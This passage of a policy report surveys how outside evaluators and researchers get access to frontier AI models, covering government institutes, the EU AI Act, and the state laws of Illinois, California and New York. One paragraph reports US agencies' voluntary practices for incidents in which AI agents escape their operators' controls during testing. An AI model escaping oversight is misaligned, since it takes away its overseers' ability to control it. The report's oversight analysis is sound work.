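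Apollo also says embedding could fail if evaluators lack the access they need, have too few resources, or produce findings that carry little weight in the developer's decisions. Its pilot at OpenAI will test all three. Apollo has six people for four months, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo will publish two reports, and according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. These lists deal with missing access fairly well, but they don't oblige OpenAI to change a training run or delay a release if a claim turns out to be false. AEF-1's independence conditions wouldn't either. A protocol could at least require the developer to respond publicly by a fixed date.

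### Where this leaves academics

A standard written by evaluators will deal with evaluators' problems. The September letter has five detailed conditions for embedded teams. Near the end, one sentence asks for broader access for independent researchers, but the letter sets no minimum terms for that access. A sociologist who wants to study how a chatbot treats users with strong accents doesn't need to be embedded at Anthropic, but she does need a stable model version and an account that the company won't suspend.

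Academics had asked for shared rules well before the Evaluator Forum existed. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop that researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held in October 2024. Many speakers wanted legal protection for outside testers, more standardised methods and common terms. Professors spoke at the Evaluator Forum's launch and dozens of academics signed its letter, but signing doesn't give them a vote on the next version of AEF-1.

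One of its own members, the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives a related warning in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. If evaluators who specialise in catastrophic risk write the access rules, they could easily give discrimination and privacy low priority without intending to.

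Academics also can't use the evaluators' method, because a developer may need a report from METR but not from any particular doctoral student. If academics refused the terms of Anthropic's research programme, the company would be under little pressure to change them. Evaluators could give academics some bargaining power, for instance by requiring the developer to keep each tested version available to outside researchers for a year after the report. That would let academics check the evaluators' work as well as the developer's, which some evaluators would not welcome.

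## Government AI institutes and standards organisations as coordinators

A government institute could negotiate better terms for academics, who can't press developers for them the way METR can. Britain and the United States each have an institute that already tests unreleased models from several companies. But those companies gave access to the institutes' own staff, and there is little public evidence that either institute has extended that access to outside researchers, so arranging it for others would be largely new work.

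### What the institutes have agreed with developers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and publishes methods and software for other evaluators, including Inspect, a free program for running tests and recording the results. The institute has no statutory right to access developers' models, so it relies on companies' consent, and little is public about the terms of its testing agreements. Government bodies don't always get generous terms. The institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only a few days.

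The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It too works through voluntary agreements, and signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

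In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the work as evaluation before release and "targeted research". Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests take place in classified environments. These accounts don't give a minimum number of days, a depth of access or a procedure for disagreements.

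In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the name changed because an executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created another route by which the US government can see models before release. It works in four steps:

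1. Agencies measure models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may submit such a model to the government up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the agencies may choose those partners together.
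4. The partners get the model early, ahead of its general release.

The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order's longest review period is 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, which roughly equals the shortest period that Charnock and colleagues recommend for low-risk models.

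CAISI has a supporting role. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which concentrate on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. But the NSA runs the benchmark, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it significant that an intelligence agency leads the evaluation of commercial AI. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret threshold with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act.

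The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. Outside evaluators therefore had no public criteria for judging whether they could become trusted partners.

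### Why an institute might do the job well

Security is the best reason to use an institute. An institute could lend its security-cleared employees and isolated computers to university groups that have neither. For the four researchers who want to read a model's activations for eight weeks, the institute could check their identities and conflicts of interest, agree on the model version and dates with the developer, and have the team work on its machines. Its engineers would inspect any files the team wanted to take away. The developer would sign one contract with an institute it already knows, and could reuse the arrangement for the next team.

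Institute staff can also judge whether an access request makes technical sense, because they run similar tests themselves. If a developer claimed that a study needed only the model's outputs, staff who had tried such work with outputs alone could check that claim against their own experience.

The US centre has broad working relations with developers, including announced agreements with five companies. The five include xAI (now SpaceXAI), which was not on the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 membership list, but not Amazon or Meta, which were.

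Neither institute sells models, and both are publicly funded, so they lose no revenue by publishing a harsh report. They can still lose access, because a company that dislikes a report may decline to renew a voluntary agreement. METR faces much the same risk.

An institute could also accredit evaluators without hosting them. NIST has done this for encryption, where private laboratories it accredits test companies' products against a federal standard. An accredited AI evaluator could show every developer the same certificate, but the four university researchers would still need somewhere to work.

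Either scheme would need the developers' consent again, because a company that let officials see a model in confidence hasn't agreed to give access to a doctoral student who plans to publish.

### Trusted partners and the Scale AI agreement

The trusted partners are the nearest thing to a government scheme for giving outsiders early access. But their purpose, as quoted in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". A power company, for example, might use a model to find and fix holes in its software before criminals could use the same model to find them. That is a good reason to give the company early access, but it would not be studying the model.

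The US institute's agreement with Scale AI, which builds testing and evaluation systems for governments and businesses, looked more promising for outside evaluators. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the partnership, announced in February 2025, uses a type of contract for joint research between the government and a private company. Scale knew how to build tests, and the government knew more about the risks and could bring people together.

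Their first published product, a benchmark called DualChem, appeared in October 2026, about 20 months later. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models often answered a question even after recognising that someone could misuse the answer. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

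DualChem gives the government a test it can trust more than a public one, but it offers little precedent for access. FedScoop's account mentions no unreleased models that Scale could study under the agreement, and no accreditation that another evaluator could apply for. The government chose the subject, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said it also has to analyse the results and decide what to do about them. He thought Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cares about, but he would not describe the company's other work with the centre.

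More recently the US centre has encouraged outside evaluation without arranging it. On 16 October it joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that developers work with independent auditors and evaluators to assess their controls and monitoring, and share information about incidents and near misses with the centre and the NSA. The information sharing partly matches Hurel and colleagues' proposal to pool lessons from security incidents. The article doesn't mention any terms for the auditors' access.

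### The International Network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the AI institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators.

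The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers, and assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test. Much of it is practical advice for new evaluators, such as adjusting prompts on 70 to 80% of the test questions and keeping the rest for the final measurement, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions that determine the result.

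Its advice on access concerns what evaluators should record once they have a model:

- the exact version of the model;
- the provider that ran it, because two providers can run the same model with different results;
- whether its safeguards were on or off, and why;
- any attempts to get round the safeguards, and what happened.

Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, in case a technical fault has weakened the model they received.

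These would be good clauses in an access protocol. A reader comparing two reports could see whether both evaluators had tested a model without its safeguards. But the guidance has no section on how to obtain a model with its safeguards off, or what to do if the developer refuses. The Network also left out attacks on safeguards, most testing of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Ordinary customer access is often inadequate for these kinds of work.

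UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises essays that several members published alongside the guidance. France's institute recommends that evaluators who are short of time, computing, expertise or access start with light tests and be clear about which decision the results will inform. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible, but may withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil a test for future use. These grounds for withholding are narrower than those in OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce, which also protect confidential business information. If the Network adopted the Canadian position as guidance, evaluators could cite it when they negotiate a redaction clause. The members' next task is to agree on practices for testing agents.

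### From a NIST draft to an international standard

Standards organisations work by consensus among national committees, which gives their documents wide acceptance but takes time. NIST started its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 to speed up standards development and involve more people. A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST writes with public input and then hands to the private committees that normally develop standards. NIST chose AI testing as one of two pilot topics.

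NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a route in which NIST collects comments, writes a draft and invites comments again. The draft then goes to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the relevant joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, the usual international process begins, and NIST has no more influence over the text than any other contributor to a national delegation.

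ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, much longer than Apollo's entire four-month assignment at OpenAI. National bodies typically have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal, at least 8 to comment on a committee draft, 12 to vote on a near-final text, and 8 for a last vote that they can sometimes skip. These steps add up to 40 weeks, not counting the time it takes to write and revise the text. If SC 42 accepted a project at the start of 2027, the standard would probably appear around the start of 2030.

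Even then, the testing standard would not settle access. The outline has five clauses, covering scope, references, definitions, basic concepts, and a process for setting objectives and choosing methods. NIST kept it general because testing methods are changing too fast for detailed rules. The outline lists things an evaluation may require, such as available data and information about the system's owner, which is the closest it comes to addressing access. It also states that an evaluator may be unable to see some or all of the training data. It treats missing information as a limit that evaluators work within, whereas an access protocol would state which information a developer has to supply.

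A later draft could still help with vocabulary, for instance by settling whether grey-box access covers fine-tuning. NIST's initial list of terms includes "testing", "evaluation" and "validity", but not the levels of access. Drafters of clauses that change quickly, such as those setting the number of days or the depth of access, would do better to start elsewhere. ISO and IEC have a fast-track procedure for existing standards that begins at the vote on a near-final text, so evaluators could use a document like AEF-1 for a few years, correct it, and then look for a national body willing to submit it.

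### A mandate that each administration can rewrite

A research programme that lasts several years needs a coordinator whose purpose stays roughly the same. The British institute, the American centre and the International Network have all dropped "safety" from their names. The Congressional Research Service also describes a shift in US priorities away from safety, including building human values into AI, and towards security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements within two years, for a new administration.

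Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, describes a centre in some disorder. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre still issues guidance, but it has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A coordinator that does not publish its own findings would be in a weak position to insist that developers let others publish theirs.

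Two former officials also told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is hard to know how much has changed. But researchers whose access depended on the centre would have reason to worry, because they might be unable to tell whether a refusal was made on political or security grounds.

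The focus on national security limits which researchers would benefit. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's emphasis on secrecy and executive discretion overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A study of how a chatbot treats people with strong accents would probably not get priority in a programme about weapons and hacking. Clearance, one of the institutes' main attractions for developers, would also keep out many academics. US security clearances normally require citizenship, many doctoral students in AI come from abroad, and nobody can put classified results in a thesis. An institute could run a separate, unclassified programme for university researchers, but it would need another set of agreements with developers.

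Ropes & Gray thinks companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary executive order, because it creates review periods, a class of trusted partners and a system for sharing information about vulnerabilities. A developer might submit a model because its competitors do, or because a big customer asks whether it did. But this pressure would apply only to what the order covers, and the order doesn't ask developers to give access to academics or independent evaluators.

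### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its duties include dealing with AI companies, consumers and public interest groups on the government's behalf, so researchers seeking better access now have another office to persuade.

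The Force may return the work to industry. Clayton could permit companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be an obvious candidate. The US centre might then supply tests and technical advice while the companies' organisation decided who qualified as an auditor. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what part government testing plays if the largest companies are also building their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators.

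On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards for them to check. The reported milestones include no minimum access for the auditors and no role for the US centre. If the Force wanted the centre to write common access terms before the auditors signed their contracts, the centre had four weeks from the meeting to do so.

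## Regulators with legal power over access

The White House accord is voluntary, so the auditors companies hire under it will depend on the companies' goodwill. Legislatures can require companies to cooperate. The European Union has given its regulator the power to demand access to a model, and Illinois will soon require large developers to open their records to a paid auditor. But neither law gives university researchers the right to study a model.

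### What only a law can do

A law applies even to companies that would never adopt standard access terms voluntarily. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based and whether or not it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

A law can also set minimum terms that developers and evaluators can't waive. Without one, evaluators who insist on good terms can lose work to a new testing firm that accepts worse ones. If a statute requires 20 days of access and a published report, a five-day confidential review doesn't satisfy it, so the developer gains nothing by hiring a firm that offers one.

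A law can also punish refusal. A developer will refuse terms whose burden outweighs the value it places on a credible report, unless the expected penalty for refusing is greater than the difference. The penalty must be likely as well as large, so a regulator that never uses its powers may not change the developer's decision.

Legislation would also remove much of the antitrust problem with joint promises to delay releases for testing, because companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another if the law required the delay.

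### The EU's powers to see documents and models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the European Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of that supervision. Until 2 August 2026, the office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It now has three powers, designed to escalate: it can request documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model.

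Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the scientific panel can lead to a systemic-risk investigation. Before any evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.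 These rules suit an investigation better than routine testing of every new model.

The Commission filled in the details 13 days before the powers took effect, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Each access decision must specify what the developer has to provide, by what means and by when. Depending on the purpose, the Commission can ask for:

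- access through an API;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is being used;
- everything the developer's own employees can see, and possibly more.

That goes further than AL3, the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection and the number of requests it must handle, so a developer can't formally grant access but make it too slow for evaluators to finish their tests. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show which tests the evaluators ran.

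Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act.

### Experts working for the Commission

Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, select experts through public procurement, or invite applications and keep a standing list. METR or a university laboratory could therefore get deep access to a closed model without the developer's consent.

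The developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or skill, but it has no veto like the one OpenAI holds over Transluce's team.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contract the expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Most of the best-known evaluators have such contracts. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have 2026 agreements with the companies the Commission is most likely to investigate. These contracts don't automatically exclude anyone, but if the Commission read the rule strictly, it would lose many of the people who know how to do the work.

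Appointed experts must also keep sensitive information confidential, and the rules on their appointment give them no right to publish their findings. The Commission decides what question they study, so they can't use the appointment to study something else.

The Commission had held these powers for four months by early December 2026. Its clearest public step was writing the rules for using them. It does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine for refusing access. The AI Office may have acted privately, since it can talk to a developer or request documents without telling the public. Outsiders don't yet know how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.

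### The Code of Practice

Developers face more regular demands under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models that pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't must show it another way.

The chapter requires independent external evaluators at two stages. Before release, signatories must have them test the model alongside their own staff. A signatory can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to find any. In the second case, it must count the missing test as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

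After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable versions on the market, those versions' written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Models that are similar to safe ones are again exempt. The chapter doesn't define "adequate", but it does specify which model versions evaluators can access and that access is free, points that private agreements often leave open. Developers must also publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, and they may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

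The same passage contains a safe harbor. A signatory may not retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. "Technical" retaliation would include suspending an account, which the HackerOne commitments did not clearly cover. Evaluators keep this protection if they:

- don't deliberately disrupt the service;
- don't deliberately misuse confidential user data;
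- don't use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Neither Apollo's nor Transluce's reported terms with OpenAI include such a clear limit.

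By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, so it hasn't made the code's more specific promises to outside evaluators, but the AI Act still applies to it and the Commission can demand access to its models.

This passage comes closer to helping academics than any other rule discussed here. A university group could apply for free access to a model without its usual safeguards and publish its findings. But the developer chooses among the applicants, and the safe harbor protects the evaluators it has accepted. The code gives rejected applicants no right of appeal. The access is also meant for studying systemic risks, so a sociologist studying how a chatbot treats people with strong accents would probably not qualify.

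### Illinois will require paid auditors

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year later and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

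These companies must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' published accounts of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

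An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill, set out the conditions in more detail. The developer would choose the auditor. Auditors would have to show that they were competent and had worked with specialists in frontier model safety, but the audit provisions did not require a state agency to approve them. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The ban on financial interests would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire if Anthropic still owns part of the company, but it would not stop OpenAI from doing so, because it covered only the developer and its own auditor.

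The engrossed bill also let the developer restrict the notes and copies auditors made, and require auditors to work on its premises. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It could remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but would have to describe each kind of material it removed and, as far as secrecy allowed, justify the removal.

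The auditor checks compliance, which is narrower than looking for dangers in the model. An auditor could read all of a developer's test results and find that it had kept every promise in its framework, even if the tests were poor. An auditor who wanted to run new tests could argue that the model was among the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer could answer that checking compliance takes only documents and interviews. Unless the attorney general or a court decides whether auditors are entitled to use the model, they will have to negotiate for access.

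Under the engrossed bill, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency would see less than the auditor, because they would get only a redacted audit report. The attorney general alone enforces the law, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is small for a company that may be spending billions on computing, and it is far below the EU's maximum fine.

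### California will register auditors but not require audits

In California, by contrast, the governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that govern who may call themselves an auditor but do not grant auditors any access.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations, which the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. Universities, nonprofits and companies can apply. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and set up procedures for suspending organisations that fail to meet them. The agency must consider organisations' technical skill and independence, though they may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

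But SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. An earlier version gave them a strong incentive to do so. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. A developer worried about being sued might still want an audit, but it could refuse any access it disliked.

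The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A university study of whether a model flatters its users would not normally count. Embedded work could count, for instance if an evaluator checked whether a company had followed the safety framework that California already requires it to publish.

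CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for registered auditors. They can't audit their own work or have a business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't assign anyone who held a responsible job at the company in the area under audit in the previous 12 months. Individuals can't look for or discuss a job with the company during the audit. Bak-Coleman found that AEF-1's checklist doesn't cover such job talks. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version does not.

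Registered auditors must describe in their reports any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. A similar clause would be useful in an access protocol. However, California requires auditors to give the report only to the company, so the public may never see the gaps. Accountants and accounting firms can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards.

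### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York therefore doesn't need to set qualifications for auditors or define what access they get. According to Wilson Sonsini, the RAISE Act also expressly rules out private lawsuits, so a researcher couldn't use it to sue a developer for breaking its published commitments.

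In Congress, the FRONTIER Act is still only a bill. It creates no rights for auditors or researchers unless Congress passes it.

### Who gets a right to what

The table separates three groups that the debate over "independent access" often mixes together.

| Law or code | Status | Regulator | Evaluator or auditor | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Powers apply since 2 August 2026 | Documents and the model, at any depth the evaluation needs | Access only if the Commission appoints them | No right |
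| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Reports from signatories | Testing before release, with exceptions | Can apply for free access after release; the developer selects |
| Illinois SB 315 (rules on the report from the engrossed bill) | In effect from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Redacted audit report | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No right; can read the redacted report |
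| California SB 813 | Approved 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Yearly reports from recognised organisations | State recognition, but no right of access | No right |
| California AB 1405 | Approved 9 September 2026; register due by 1 January 2029 | Information about auditors | Registration, but no right of access | No right |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Developers' disclosures and incident reports | No required audit | No right |

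The four researchers who want eight weeks with a model's activations before release could get those activations through the Commission if it decided to evaluate the model, appointed them as its experts, and wanted an answer to the same question. They would then need its permission to publish anything confidential. Under the Code of Practice, they could apply for access after release, but signatories don't have to provide activations. In Illinois, the developer would have to hire them as its auditor, and their job would be to check compliance. California could eventually recognise them as a verification organisation, but that wouldn't give them access to a model.

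The AI Act gives companies that build products on someone else's model ("downstream providers") a formal right to complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. Researchers have no equivalent right, though they can write to the office or try to interest the scientific panel in their findings.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to obtain data from large online platforms. A similar right to study AI models would need someone to vet applicants and judge requests, and the AI Act doesn't assign that job to anyone. The Illinois bill removed one small obstacle to access. In the engrossed version, giving a third party a model mainly for research or evaluation did not count as deploying it, so a developer could share an unreleased model with a university without triggering the reporting duties that come with a launch.

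### Is it too early to write these rules?

The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because auditors had no objective standards to follow, according to Citizen Portal's report on a committee hearing. The chamber thought a register without standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust.

The bill's supporters answered that it didn't require any audits. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which backed the bill, compared AI auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements. The comparison is imperfect because accountants have agreed rules on what correct accounts look like, while AI evaluators still disagree about what a good test is. The final text partly meets the chamber's objection by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist.

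The delay before these laws take effect is a more serious problem. Illinois's audit requirement will start almost 18 months after the governor's signature, and California will wait more than two years for its register. By contrast, OpenAI announced its November agreements 65 days after promising them. By 2029, the models and the ways of testing them may have changed several times. But the two states are preparing an auditing profession that later laws could use. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that more requirements would follow.

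The EU handles the problem of outdated rules better. Its regulation lists possible kinds of access but leaves the choice to each Commission decision, so the Commission can ask for something new when methods improve. The drawback is that neither the developer nor the evaluator knows in advance what "appropriate" access will mean.

### Can regulators do the technical work?

A regulator with the right to inspect a model's weights needs people who can learn something from them. The European Commission can appoint outside experts, but it may struggle to find skilled evaluators with no recent ties to developers. Illinois leaves the inspection to outside auditors, who are paid by the developers and want to be hired again the next year. Illinois could reduce the pressure to please developers by having a state agency assign the auditors, with developers still paying.

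### Trade secrets and conflicting laws

Developers also worry that forced access will spread their secrets. The Illinois bill addressed this by keeping auditors on the premises and controlling what they took away. The Commission imposes a legal duty of confidentiality and checks each expert's security before appointment. These are serious protections, but the Commission can also order a developer to stop logging what evaluators do, which keeps the company from learning which tests to prepare for but removes one way of noticing a theft. If the Commission uses this power, it will have to watch its own experts closely.

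Secrets could also reach a rival's advisers. A company accused of breaking the AI Act has a right to see the evidence, which might include documents from its competitors. The Commission's rules let named outside lawyers and technical experts, who can't pass the contents to their client, read the unredacted file. If they go to work for that company or another in the same market within three years of the investigation, they must report it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

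A developer that sells worldwide may also face several sets of rules at once. Similarities among the state laws reduce this burden. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. SB 813 also directs California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, so a company might be able to reuse a report.

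A conflict between the US government and the European Commission would be harder to settle. Suppose the Commission asked an American company for the weights of a model that the NSA had designated a covered frontier model. The US government might object on national security grounds, and the company would risk a European fine if it refused the request. The Commission could instead run its tests at the developer's own site, since its rules let each decision specify how the developer provides access. American officials might accept that more readily than sending a copy of the weights to Brussels.

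## An independent broker or public research facility

An independent broker between researchers and developers could vet applicants, a job these laws assign to nobody, and decide or recommend what access each one gets. A public research facility would also run the computers used for the research. Two American facilities already do parts of this work. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) hands out donated access to commercial models, and the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers examine the internals of open models.

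### Five proposals since 2022

Shevlane proposed a central repository because a university laboratory with a risky model of its own may not be able to afford the servers, staff and security that structured access requires. The repository would host many developers' models, much as GitHub hosts programmers' code. A supervising body would set rules for using each model and monitor whether people followed them. The leading companies have since built their own interfaces, so they have little need for such a hub. Some models are also available through another company's cloud, as OpenAI's are through Microsoft's, but no independent body appears to decide who may study them there.

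Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, were more concerned with favoritism, expecting developers with too many requests to favor people they knew. A body representing several stakeholder groups could instead mediate the requests and decide how deep each researcher's access should go. Control over the depth of access matters because a developer that leaves academics free to reach their own conclusions can still determine what they study through the permissions it grants. Seger and colleagues suggested Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce for the role. The Taskforce has since become the AI Security Institute, which has not visibly taken on the role.

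*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposes the ASPIRE framework for outside scrutiny. ASPIRE stands for access, searching attitude, proportionality to risk, independence, resources and expertise. A "searching attitude" means looking for unknown problems as well as running standard tests. Independence would require developers to give up some control over who the outside evaluators are, who pays them, what they investigate, what access they get and what happens to the results. The paper's policy recommendations include vetting, standard contracts and a shared research API, which a third party such as NAIRR could manage.

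Anderljung and colleagues also wanted at least six months of outside scrutiny before a company deployed a frontier model. Three years later, a minimum of four weeks is considered generous. Some of their other ideas resemble later rules, such as the EU Code of Practice's protection against retaliation, but nobody appears to have built the shared research API.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) recommended a standard protocol for giving researchers privileged access to closed models, and suggested that NAIRR might be well placed to set it. They worried that academics could no longer examine the most important models because they couldn't afford to build comparable ones. In a dataset of 650 notable models, university laboratories had produced about 65% of the quarter that used the most computing power in the early 2010s, but only about 10%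 in the early 2020s. They left open how to protect intellectual property without preventing thorough research, how to share access fairly between institutions, and who would watch for misuse. NAIRR now has a permanent operations center, but its published list of duties doesn't include writing an access protocol.

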